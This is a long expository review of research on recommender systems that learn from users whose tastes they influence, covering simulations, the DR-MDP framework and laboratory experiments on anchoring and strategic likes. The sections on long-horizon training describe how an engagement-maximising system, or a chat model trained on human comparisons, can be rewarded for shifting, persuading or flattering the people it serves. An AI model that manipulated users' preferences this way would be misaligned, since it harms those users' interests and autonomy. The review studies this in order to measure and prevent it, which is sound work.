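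Real listeners are less consistent than this user. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) extended the model to include randomness in users' behaviour, first by letting the user's interest fluctuate at random around its average. Interest still grows without limit if the fluctuations are bounded and favour neither direction, and if the system eventually settles on the same set of items. In their simulations, the noise only slowed the growth.

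In Khritankov and Pilkevich's model, the user loses her accumulated interest with probability q in each round and starts again from a random value. This forgetting keeps her average interest below the average step multiplied by (1/q − 1). With their average step of 0.005 and a one per cent chance of a reset, the limit is about 0.5, on a scale where interests start between −1 and 1. A listener who occasionally loses interest in chart music because of a new job or a new friend is thus partly protected, though data are needed to establish how often real listeners do this.

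These systems all treat the user's taste as something to discover, without accounting for their own influence on it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* studies a learning algorithm that assumes fixed tastes while its users' tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions, the algorithm still learns what the population has come to prefer. Those preferences depend strongly on the balance between exploration and exploitation (choosing what currently looks best), and algorithms that exploit more can push users' tastes apart.

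### Three psychological rules and one feed

Curmei and colleagues turned three effects from psychology into update rules to explain why tastes might move towards a recommended item. They describe a user's taste as a list of numbers π and each item as a list v. The user's rating of an item is the inner product ⟨π, v⟩, which is the sum of the products of matching entries.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. The rule moves her taste a fixed fraction γ of the way towards whatever she has just seen:

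π(next) = π + γ(v − π)

If we read ratings as appetites, this rule can reproduce the calculation about charts and jazz. When the service shows A, her rating of A moves towards ⟨v_A, v_A⟩ and her rating of B moves towards ⟨v_A, v_B⟩, which measures how much the two have in common. Setting γ to 0.1 and the two products to 0.9 and 0.3 gives the same numbers as before. Her appetite for the missing jazz falls only if the second product is below its current level. If the chart playlist had more in common with jazz, so that the second product was 0.7, that appetite would rise from 0.6.

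Operant conditioning is learning from reward and punishment. Under this rule, the listener's taste moves towards an item that is better than she expected from recent experience, and away from one that is worse. If the service plays A every day, she likes it more and more until her expectations catch up. A slight disappointment is then enough to turn her against it, and her interest drops to almost nothing before it recovers. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for swings like these and suggest that the formula may need revision.

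Hedonic adaptation is the return to a personal baseline after a change for better or worse. The corresponding rule moves her taste slightly back toward the baseline in each round, whatever the service plays.

The table applies these rules to ten rounds in which the service shows only A. It also includes the click rule of Jiang and colleagues and a mixture in which mere exposure and hedonic adaptation each move her taste by a tenth. The baseline for hedonic adaptation is her starting tastes.

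| Rule | Appetite for A | Appetite for B | Result of a late test of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | 0.50 | 0.60 | Latent demand |
| Mere exposure | 0.76 | 0.40 | No latent demand |
| Hedonic adaptation | 0.50 | 0.60 | Latent demand |
| Mere exposure and hedonic adaptation | 0.68 | 0.47 | Slightly more demand than the estimate of 0.40, but less than for A |
| Operant conditioning | Swings | Depends on the swings and on what B shares with A | Depends on the timing |
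| Click rule | Drifts towards an extreme | 0.60 | Latent demand |

The effect of exploration also depends on the rule for how preferences change. In simulations by Curmei and colleagues that used the mere-exposure rule, a random feed left users with weak, shifting tastes, whereas a system that always recommended the item with the highest predicted rating drew them to a single item. Under hedonic adaptation alone, the choice of recommender did not affect users' final tastes.

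Experiments support each effect, but most of them tested only brief encounters. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment with pictures of made-up products, in which each further exposure raised people's ratings of a product's shape by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the display drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity, the gain was only 0.03 points. In a study of hedonic adaptation, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. Neither result is enough to infer how a listener's taste changes over a year.

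In other models, an item's effect depends on what the user already thinks. In Dean and Morgenstern (2022), *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, people move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. The same playlist of chart hits can therefore make a mild fan like the music more and a mild sceptic dislike it more. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, include confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's beliefs. They find that when everyone gets the same recommendation, the population can settle in either of two stable states, so the sender may get an unintended result.

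### Starting points and outside data

Generative models add to the feedback loop because they can stop producing what nobody picks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that generates several candidates, lets users pick one, and trains its next version on the picks, while users' tastes move a small fraction of the way towards the average output, much as in the mere-exposure effect.

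If the training data consist only of users' picks, the model can end up producing only one kind of thing, and users' tastes can settle on it. This can happen with any kind that starts with a large enough share of the output, if tastes also start close enough to it. If enough of the training data come from a fixed outside collection, however, the system reaches the same end state from every starting point.

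Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and ten classes of picture. When the simulated users initially wanted aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 to over 95 per cent in twenty rounds. When they initially wanted cats, cats became dominant instead. When 90 per cent of the data came from outside, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. When half the data came from outside and users initially wanted aeroplanes, the shares of frogs, horses, ships and trucks each ended at 6 to 8 per cent.

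The experiment is better evidence of narrowing than of adaptation. The simulated users wanted nothing but aeroplanes from the first round, so they had no need to adapt, and their tastes moved by only one per cent per round anyway. Varying that rate mainly changed how fast tastes moved, and the takeover still happened.

The mathematical guarantee is also much narrower than the experimental result. It requires η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where η is the share of training data that comes from users' picks and the two L's grow steeply as users discriminate more sharply between candidates. If users choose almost at random, the picks can make up at most about a sixth of the data. At the sharpness used in the experiments, the limit is less than one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues describe these constants as worst cases, and the runs with 10 per cent picks suggest that far less outside data is enough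 in practice, though this evidence comes from only a handful of simulations that the theorem does not cover.

### Listeners who do not know what they like

A listener may also turn down jazz because she is wrong about her own taste, which makes her more like Aesop's fox than like someone whose desire has changed. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models people who have fixed true tastes but must discover them by experience.

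In the model, a provider offers a bundle of goods, such as a mixed playlist. The consumer compares her enjoyment of the bundle, which includes some random noise, with what she expected. She then revises her estimate of each good, using everything she remembers about which goods came together. Mathematically, this revision is a linear regression on her own history.

A listener can enjoy a bundle and learn nothing from it. Suppose chart music is worth 0.5 to her and jazz 0.6, but she believes the values are 0.7 and 0.4. She expects a playlist with equal parts of each to be worth 0.55, which is its true value. Her two errors cancel, so on average she has no reason to revise either belief. A provider who knew her errors could design bundles like this to keep selling her the good she overrates.

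A surprise about one good can also change her estimates of goods she is not consuming. In an example with four goods, she has tried each one alone, and has also tried the first with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth. She now tries the first again and finds it one unit better than expected, so her estimate of it rises by about 0.38. If the first good is better than she thought, it probably contributed more to the bundle she had with the second, so her estimate of the second falls by about 0.15. Her estimate of the third then rises by 0.06, and her estimate of the fourth falls by 0.03.

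The consumer learns fastest in the long run by trying each good alone, equally often. With n goods, t experiences of standard size and noise of variance σ², her expected total squared error is at least σ²n²/t, and this schedule achieves that minimum. If a good disappears from every bundle, she never learns its exact value. A provider who knows nothing about her tastes can slow her learning most by repeating the combinations she has already had most often, which is roughly what a recommender biased towards popular items does. Della Lena and colleagues show that, in a simplified market, a monopolist who expects customers to be disappointed on average earns most from such bundles.

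Few listeners work out their tastes by regression, and the model probably overstates how well people remember and how consistently they reason. Still, it affects how one should test for latent demand. If the service only offers jazz, this listener will turn it down, just like a listener who has lost her taste for it, so the test has to get her to hear some. After enough jazz, her estimate should settle at the true value of 0.6, but the mere-exposure effect would also raise a listener's rating. Telling the two explanations apart would require seeing where her rating levels off, or whether further plays keep raising it.

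### Users who hold back

In most of these models, users take whatever the system gives them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) considers users who skip some recommendations to protect their opinions.

An opinion in this model is a number between −1 and 1. If the user clicks, her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her current one and the recommendation. If she doesn't click, the recommendation drops out of the average and her opinion drifts back towards the original. With the weights from the paper's experiments (0.25 on the original opinion, 0.2 on the current one and 0.55 on the recommendation), the opinion of a user who starts at −1 and always clicks on material at +1 crosses zero and settles at about 0.38.

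Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare this user, who always clicks, with two others. One clicks less and less whatever happens, so her opinion returns to −1 but she stops using the platform. The other clicks less only when her opinion has moved further than she will accept, and she can keep using the platform at a reduced rate. Each user's score is what she gains from clicking minus a penalty for the change in her opinion. In an experiment that weighted the two equally, the user who adjusted scored highest and the one who always clicked scored lowest. The platform, however, earned the most from the user who always clicked.

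A later version, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, makes clicking random and adds the influence of friends. The user lowers her probability of clicking every time her opinion has moved too far, and never raises it again. If constant clicking would have moved her opinion past her limit, the probability falls to zero in the long run. The platform still influences her through her friends, who keep clicking. Clicking less leaves her better off if she cares enough about keeping her opinion, but worse off if she mainly wants to be entertained.

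Two of the model's assumptions favour resistance. The score counts every departure from the original opinion as a loss, so someone who discovered through a recommender that she loved jazz would count as worse off. The model also assumes that a user recovers her original opinion by abstaining, but if her taste had adapted to the absence of jazz, skipping chart songs would not restore it.

Users who hold back also change what the system learns, because a recommender that retrains on clicks gets most of its data from those who hold back least. Users who leave distort the data further. *Stay or Stray* (2026) models this with a majority group and a niche group, both with fixed tastes. How often each group uses the system changes along with the system's parameters.

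### Telling the rules apart

A single model can refute a general claim. The calculation with fixed tastes proves that a service can make perfect forecasts without offering people what they most want, and no study of real listeners could overturn that. Researchers can also use models to find which conditions an outcome depends on, such as whether clicks reinforce interest, whether users ever forget, or how much of the training data comes from outside the feedback loop.

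These models cannot show whether people behave as they assume. In the calculation about charts and jazz, tastes moved by a tenth per round, and the estimate for B came true after about ten rounds. If tastes moved by a thousandth per round, B would still be at 0.597 after ten rounds and would take about 1,100 rounds to fall to 0.40, so the service would have plenty of time to discover its mistake. The mathematics cannot establish which speed is realistic. The same limit applies to the models in which recommenders gain by shifting their users' tastes, or in which a chat model's users trust it too much to correct it.

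Dean and colleagues reviewed models of recommenders and found that most aim to anticipate or control harmful effects on society. Few help to monitor what happens between real systems and real users. They argue that a model used for monitoring must have measurable quantities, so that data can contradict it. Many learning algorithms, for example, assume that a user's response to an option has a fixed distribution. Dean and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Leqi and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it did not hold. That result rules out fixed responses but leaves open which of the other rules is right.

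Based on the table, a sharper test would be for a service to hide jazz from randomly chosen listeners for different lengths of time before bringing it back. Under mere exposure, demand for jazz should be weaker the longer it was missing, provided jazz has little in common with what replaced it. Under the click rule or a full return to baseline, the length of the gap should not matter.

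## Simulations of recommenders that learn from users they have influenced

Researchers who cannot experiment on a real service can simulate users, record their clicks, retrain a recommender on those clicks and repeat the cycle many times. Because the researchers set the users' true tastes, they can compare those tastes with the clicks, which they could not do with a usage log alone.

### Retraining when tastes stay fixed

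Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Their 100 simulated users have tastes that never change. In each round, every user picks one item that she has not had before. She takes the one with the highest product of

(position in the list)^(−0.8) × (value she expects from the item)

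The first factor reflects people's habit of clicking near the top. It is 1 for the item in first place and about 0.28 for the item in fifth. Suppose a chart song that a listener values at 0.3 is first and a jazz record that she values at 0.9 is fifth. She plays the chart song, because 0.9 × 0.28 is about 0.25, which is less than 0.3. The log then records a play of the chart song, although she still prefers the jazz record.

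The experiment compared four common algorithms with a random recommender and an "ideal" one that ranks items by the users' true tastes. To measure uniformity, the researchers took pairs of similar users and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. For example, two listeners who have each played ten records, four of them the same, score 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the overlap the same users had under ideal recommendations.

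When Chaney and colleagues trained each algorithm only once, after 50 rounds, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained in every round after the tenth, all four algorithms pushed the overlap above the ideal level, and it kept growing without a corresponding rise in users' enjoyment. They show the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

Users who enjoyed their items less than they would have under the ideal recommender had generally become more like their nearest neighbours. An algorithm that represents someone's taste badly could cause both effects, so this doesn't prove that uniformity caused the loss. The users know, on average, 98 per cent of an item's value before they choose it, so a recommender can add little to what they know, and the simulation may understate its benefits. In a preliminary test, the researchers reweighted the training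 data to correct for what the system had recommended. This raised enjoyment and reduced uniformity, which suggests that some of the damage from retraining is avoidable.

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) used about a million real ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films. In each of 20 simulated rounds, three algorithms recommended films, simulated users accepted some of them, and the algorithms retrained. Over the rounds, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and fewer of the catalogue's films appeared in anyone's list. The mix of genres in users' profiles moved away from its starting point, and it moved further for women than for men. Men had supplied about three quarters of the ratings, so the algorithms tended to recommend films that men had rated.

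Whether a simulated user accepts a film depends only on its place in her list, and her rating depends on her usual ratings, the film's average rating and chance. A woman who hates war films would accept one at the top of her list as readily as any other film in that position. Mansoury and colleagues make clear that the system's representation of people's tastes changes while the tastes themselves do not. Their experiment illustrates how someone reading a log could conclude that women had acquired men's taste in films when the women had only accepted what they were offered.

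### Simulations from 2026

More recent simulations use newer algorithms and more realistic retraining schedules, and their results are more mixed. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of monthly retraining with eight algorithms, based on the histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user takes an item from the recommendations instead of choosing for herself.

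They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and close to 1 if a few items take nearly all the sales. On the Amazon data, the SpectralCF algorithm raised the coefficient for the whole population from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Three of the algorithms more than doubled the overlap between customers. On Last.fm, the overlap between listeners rose by at most about 15 per cent, and with one algorithm it fell slightly. Narrowing across the population therefore depended heavily on the algorithm and on what people were consuming.

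The results for individuals are harder to interpret. At the end of the two years, users who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied histories. But variety fell over the months no matter how often users followed recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in variety is an illusion and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes.

However, the simulation includes an adoption rate of zero, where the recommender cannot narrow anyone's choices because nobody follows it. Since the decline looked similar at all adoption rates, the recommender seems to have added little to it. Part of the cause may be the model of unaided choice, in which two fifths of the items a user considers are ones she has already consumed often. The measure may also contribute. If a listener plays one favourite record every day and tries one new record a week,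 her habits never change, but the Gini coefficient of her whole history rises from 0.38 after one week to 0.78 after ten.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers whose interests could change. A language model played 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys. In each of 15 rounds, it picked one item from a list for each shopper, and it occasionally rewrote the shopper's profile based on everything the shopper had picked. The experiment compared older recommenders, which score each product separately, with generative ones, which produce a product's code piece by piece, as a chat model produces a sentence. With the generative systems, each shopper's recommendations generally stayed broader and shoppers became alike more slowly, though the codes the systems produced also became more concentrated.

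The simulation is useful for comparing recommenders because all of them faced the same kind of shopper, but it is much weaker evidence about people. A simulated shopper that updates its interests based on its own purchases makes the same inference as the recommender, and it may treat whatever it chose from a limited list as something it likes. Yang and colleagues limit this by keeping a profile from the shopper's real history as an anchor, but the simulation still builds in some adaptation.

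In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) mostly avoid simulating users' choices. By default, their system adds its recommendations to the next round's training data as if users had consumed them, though the researchers can replace a share of these with choices that real users made. This design isolates the learning step of the feedback loop and does not test how users would respond to the recommendations. They found that components based on language models can amplify the advantage of popular items and gradually make exposure patterns self-reinforcing.

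### Why a long horizon can reward changing the user

Tastes can also drift as a by-product of recommendation, as in the model of Jiang and colleagues and in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a Facebook research paper. Training a system to maximise long-term engagement creates a different problem, because changing users' tastes can then raise the system's score.

Suppose a service plays a listener ten tracks a week. If they are jazz, she finishes five. If they are chart music, she finishes three a week for the first four weeks and seven a week after that, once she is used to it. After four weeks, jazz leads by 20 finished tracks to 12. The two are level at 40 after eight weeks, and chart music leads by 124 to 100 after twenty. A system trained to maximise next week's total will play jazz, and one trained to maximise the total over twenty weeks will play chart music. By her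 original taste, twenty weeks of chart music are worth only 60 finished tracks.

Researchers call this an incentive to influence the user. "Incentive" here means only that the highest-scoring policy changes her. The system needs no concept of taste, since training reinforces whatever sequence of recommendations produced more engagement.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version for a simplified setting in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first. If the average score per step can be higher after the change than is possible without it, changing the person is the best policy over a sufficiently long horizon. In the example, the average is 7 after the change and 5 without it.

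A longer horizon can also remove a recommender's incentive to show clickbait. Clickbait raises clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less, so a system that looks one step ahead will show it and a system that looks further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that live tests of longer-horizon components at YouTube changed watch time by less than one per cent, which does not show whether anyone's tastes changed.

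### Users who adopt convenient preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a 2022 paper also led by Micah Carroll, tests the incentive in a simulation. The simulation represents tastes and items as directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as her taste, 0 if it is at right angles to her taste, and −1 if it points the opposite way.

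The rule for how tastes change is adapted from a theory of chosen preferences by the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose what to like. A user predicts what her future feeds will contain and tends to adopt a taste that those feeds would satisfy. She balances this against her present taste, which gets a weight of 0.9. She expects items in proportion to the cubes of their current shares, which exaggerates whatever is common now. For example, if her feed is 60 per cent chart music and 40 per cent jazz, she expects future feeds to be about 77 per cent chart music and 23 per cent jazz. Because her taste responds to what she expects to be able to get, it is close to an adaptive preference, although Elster's fox, unlike her, does not choose his preference.

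The simulated users start with tastes around 130 degrees. The researchers designed the simulation so that users choose most consistently when their tastes are near 270 degrees, with a smaller peak in consistency near 80 degrees. Consistent users more reliably pick the items they value most, so a system gets more engagement from them.

One recommender learned to maximise immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. The researchers valued the items users chose according to three sets of tastes: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed. They call changes in taste under a random feed "natural preference shifts". They also trained a penalised version of each recommender to maximise the sum of the three values, so it scored lower when it moved users away from their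 initial or "natural" tastes.

| Value of chosen items | Immediate | Long-run | Immediate, penalised | Long-run, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By "natural" tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Long-run training raised engagement by almost a third and moved users towards 270 degrees. Judged by users' initial tastes, the items they ended up choosing were worth about as much as items picked without regard to those tastes. A company that looked only at engagement would see an improvement. The recommender trained for immediate engagement moved users in the same direction, but less far.

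The penalty largely prevented the shift. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is about 30 per cent below what the unpenalised long-run system achieved, and a company might be unwilling to accept that.

### Predicting the shift from a log

A company cannot observe its users' tastes, so the researchers also tried to assess recommenders from logs. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories that recorded only what users had seen and chosen. The network estimates a user's current taste. Combined with an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices, this estimate predicts the user's next choice, and the prediction can be checked against the log. Researchers can then use the model to simulate how users would respond to a recommender that nobody has deployed yet.

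A penalised system that learned entirely from this model reached a true total of 15.52, close to the 16.05 in the table. The model also correctly ranked the penalised systems above the unpenalised ones. But it greatly overestimated the value of items from the system that had shifted users most, putting it at 1.28 by initial tastes and 2.05 by "natural" tastes, when the true figures were −0.08 and −1.09. An engineer who trusted these estimates would have thought that the items still suited users' old tastes moderately well.

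The method also needs a roughly correct rule for how tastes produce choices, and nobody knows that rule for real users. The method tolerated one moderately wrong rule but did worse when the researchers made the rule less accurate.

### What the experiment assumes

The researchers say they chose a setting in which a long-run system would act on its incentive to shift preferences. If every taste on the circle were equally easy to serve, the system would gain nothing by moving users to 270 degrees. The figures in the table therefore show that ordinary training for engagement can find and exploit the difference when some tastes yield more engagement than others, but they don't estimate what happens on any real platform. The researchers suggest that real tastes might differ in this way because a platform may have more content for some of them, and because strong tastes may produce more engagement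 than mild ones.

The simulated users also have to choose something from every feed. A real listener who dislikes the first weeks of chart music can close the app or cancel her subscription, and that risk would make changing her taste less profitable.

The researchers used a random feed as a practical approximation of the experience of a user who has access to everything and can take it all in. A random feed is a doubtful substitute for natural conditions, because people without a recommender don't sample a catalogue at random. They hear music at friends' houses and on the radio, and they search for things they already know.

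A random feed poses a worse problem for adaptive preferences, because it reproduces the gaps in the catalogue. The simulated catalogue contained equal amounts of everything. If a music service instead had 95 per cent chart music and 5 per cent jazz, a random feed would have the same shares. A listener who cubes those shares to predict what she will be offered would expect almost no jazz, so she may well lose her taste for it. This change would count as natural under the measure, and a recommender that caused it would not be penalised for moving her away from her "natural" taste. The loss would show up only in the comparison with her initial taste, and only if she still liked jazz when the measurements began.

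The penalty can also block changes that a listener would welcome. Suppose a recommender could introduce her to jazz that she would come to value at 1. The jazz is worth only 0.2 by her initial taste and 0.2 by the taste she would have had under a random feed, so it scores 1.4 in total. Chart music that she values at 0.6 by all three standards scores 1.8, so the penalised system recommends chart music instead. The researchers accept that their list of "safe" shifts is incomplete and that the penalty will apply to some harmless changes.

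### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues took up this problem in 2024 with the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In a DR-MDP, the person's state of mind can also change, and each state of mind has its own reward function, so the same action can get different scores depending on which reward function is used.

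In the main example, an AI system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. Doing nothing scores 0. In one possible sequence, the system shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row.

If each showing is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him scores higher than leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-run engagement implicitly use this standard.

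The total is 300 by Bob's final preferences, and even a single showing would be worth 100, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. They suggest that the usual training of chat models on human comparisons comes close to this standard, because people judge an answer after it may have already persuaded or flattered them.

Evaluating by Bob's initial preferences gives −300, which protects him here. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, a system using the same standard would keep him one. If he later changed his mind on his own, the best policy by that standard would be to change it back.

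Scoring an AI system by a person's initial preferences can reward it for changing them into someone who regrets the change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him until he becomes one. He then dislikes the life, which scores −10 per step under his new preferences, but the assistant keeps him at it.

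Using the "natural" preferences of the 2022 experiment as the standard does not solve the problem either. The man would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so this standard also favours making him a poet.

These examples are small and use invented numbers, but they are enough to refute the claim that any of these standards is always safe. They also show that the mathematics can't be used to distinguish good influence from bad. If the system recommended difficult modern jazz instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated it at first but later loved it, every number would stay the same, but many people would be glad that the system had persisted.

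Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious standard, under which a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The system then picks an acceptable policy that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This standard permits influence that all the versions welcome, but Bob gets neither the conspiracy theories nor the jazz, because his original self objects to both.

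Kanwal and Tran conclude that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers must say which changes are acceptable. One possible criterion is Bruckner's test of whether the person, on reflection, is glad to have her preference, but the converted Bob would pass it.

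## Laboratory experiments on taste, judgement and behaviour

In a simulation, researchers have to supply the rule by which tastes change. In a laboratory, they can randomly assign real people to see different things and compare what they do. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to what people saw, but they may still not know whether it changed people's tastes. Someone who gives a song an extra star may have come to like it more, deferred to a number on the screen, or hoped to hear more songs like it.

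### A number on the screen

Many recommenders display a prediction of how much the user will like an item. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley, Joseph Konstan, John Riedl and colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested whether these predictions affect users' ratings. They experimented on MovieLens, the university team's film recommendation site. Users re-rated films, and some saw "predictions" that differed from their earlier ratings. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, users were generally consistent but tended to move towards the false prediction, sometimes far enough to turn a negative rating into a positive one. When users rated films for the first time, they leaned towards the prediction whether or not the researchers had skewed it. Users also expressed dissatisfaction when the predictions were inaccurate.

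The users who re-rated films did so from memory, so the number they saw could not have changed how much they had enjoyed the film. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, a 2011 workshop paper, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether a number also affects a judgement that people form on the spot. In their first experiment, 206 people watched at least twenty minutes of the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five. Before or after the episode, most participants read that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 1.5 or 4.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. They told some participants that the system was at an early stage and its prediction was tentative.

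In a second experiment, viewers saw a real recommender's predictions, raised by 1.5 points for some and lowered by 1.5 for others. In a third, 61 people rated jokes after seeing predictions shifted by various amounts, up to 1.5 points in either direction. The table compares ratings given after a high number with ratings given after a low one, where the two numbers, or the two shifts, were three points apart.

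| Comparison | People | Gap in average rating | Pull per point shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, number shown before viewing | 60 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, number shown after viewing | 57 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, number shown before viewing and called tentative | 60 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Programme picked by a real recommender | 98 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | 61 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

Psychologists call this effect anchoring. The second row is the most informative about taste. People saw the number after the episode, so it cannot have made the episode funnier to watch, but it moved their ratings about as much as a number shown beforehand. The effect therefore seems to arise when people turn an experience into a rating.

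The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), concludes that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, so people are not just reacting automatically to any number they see. The sitcom experiment is only weak evidence for this, because the difference between 0.70 and 0.25 is about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Later experiments by the same team also found that predicted ratings pulled people's own ratings toward them. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* compared ways of displaying a recommendation and found that graphical displays biased people's ratings less than numbers did, though no display removed the bias. Part of the effect came from the prediction and the answer being on compatible scales, since a viewer who reads "4.5 out of 5" and must then answer out of five can reuse that number. The difference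 between displays also suggests that much of the effect was on the ratings people gave rather than on their tastes, since it would be odd if a viewer's taste in sitcoms depended on how the prediction was displayed.

None of this shows how long the effect lasts. In the 2011 experiments, people rated each item once, right after seeing it. The researchers did not ask for a new rating a month later with no number on the screen, or offer a second episode to see who would take it.

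### What anchored ratings do to the system

The team worried more that these ratings go back into the recommender. Suppose a listener would rate a song 3 without seeing a prediction, but the service shows her a prediction of 4. If each point of difference pulls her rating by 0.35, she gives the song 3.35. The service then records an error of 0.65 when its true error was 1, so it looks more accurate than it is.

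However, the error shrinks with each new rating. If the service uses 3.35 as its prediction for a similar song, she will rate that song about 3.12, and the next one about 3.04. As long as a wrong prediction shifts her rating by less than the prediction's own error, anchoring delays the correction but does not prevent it. Konstan and Riedl's group also expected recommenders to take longer to correct themselves than people had thought. A prediction that is too low is a bigger problem, because the service may never show the song.

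*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that subtracting the effect of predicted ratings from users' own ratings afterwards works badly, probably because the effect differs so much between users and items. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the shift in the prediction and the shift in the rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 for one person to 0.87 for another. Correcting every rating by 0.35 points per point of shift in the prediction would therefore be wrong for many users.

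### Paying for stars

People can rate a song highly without spending any money, so the researchers also asked how much they would pay for one. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2017) describes three experiments with digital songs. As the researchers explain on The Lowdown Blog (2018), the participants were 169 college students, who in the first experiment saw randomly generated star ratings that they believed a system had calculated from their own preferences. According to the Carlson School at Minnesota, participants would pay 10 to 15 per cent more for each additional star.

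In the third experiment, the students had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price, so that they couldn't use the stars as a substitute for listening. The stars still had an effect. The researchers suggest that people shift from asking "Do I like this?" to "Should I like this?"

The stars may have changed what the students believed about the song or about their own taste. In the model by Della Lena and colleagues, a listener has to discover what she likes from experience, so she might reasonably treat a personal prediction as further evidence. She would revise her estimate again after playing the song fifty times. A price named within minutes of first hearing a song doesn't show whether the listener's taste has changed or only her beliefs.

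### Likes aimed at the algorithm

A user may give a song a thumbs-up more to influence what the service plays next than to rate the song. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for this strategic behaviour in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They analysed data from 657 people, who each listened for two five-minute sessions. In both sessions, the player chose songs at random from the top songs of 16 genres, regardless of what participants did.

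Only the instructions differed between groups. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to time spent on each song. They told the rest nothing about how it worked.

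People who had heard about likes and dislikes used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who had heard about listening time. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and generally moved on sooner. Because participants were assigned to groups at random and the songs came from the same pool, differences in taste are very unlikely to explain these results. The participants clicked differently because they had different beliefs about the algorithm and its purpose.

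Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Anyone told that an algorithm uses likes could take it as a request for likes. Cen and colleagues reply that people who expected recommendations also used the pause and rewind controls more, which no instruction had mentioned. This is a good defence of the result about expecting recommendations, but a weaker one of the result about likes. If participants were using likes to steer future recommendations, the information about likes should have had the most effect on those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. They suggest that participants already believed, from other services, that likes matter most.

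Some evidence suggests that people bring the habit from services they already use. The prospect of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among participants who used Spotify or similar services more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among the others.

Extra likes and dislikes may be honest, and a person who rates every song honestly gives the system better data. The participants' comments are more worrying. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another leaves songs they like unrated so that one artist does not take over their feed, and a third leaves the room while something they dislike is playing, to make their tastes harder for the system to infer. By the researchers' count, 47 per cent of participants described using such tactics on the platforms they normally use. That figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the comments and its results varied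 considerably between sessions.

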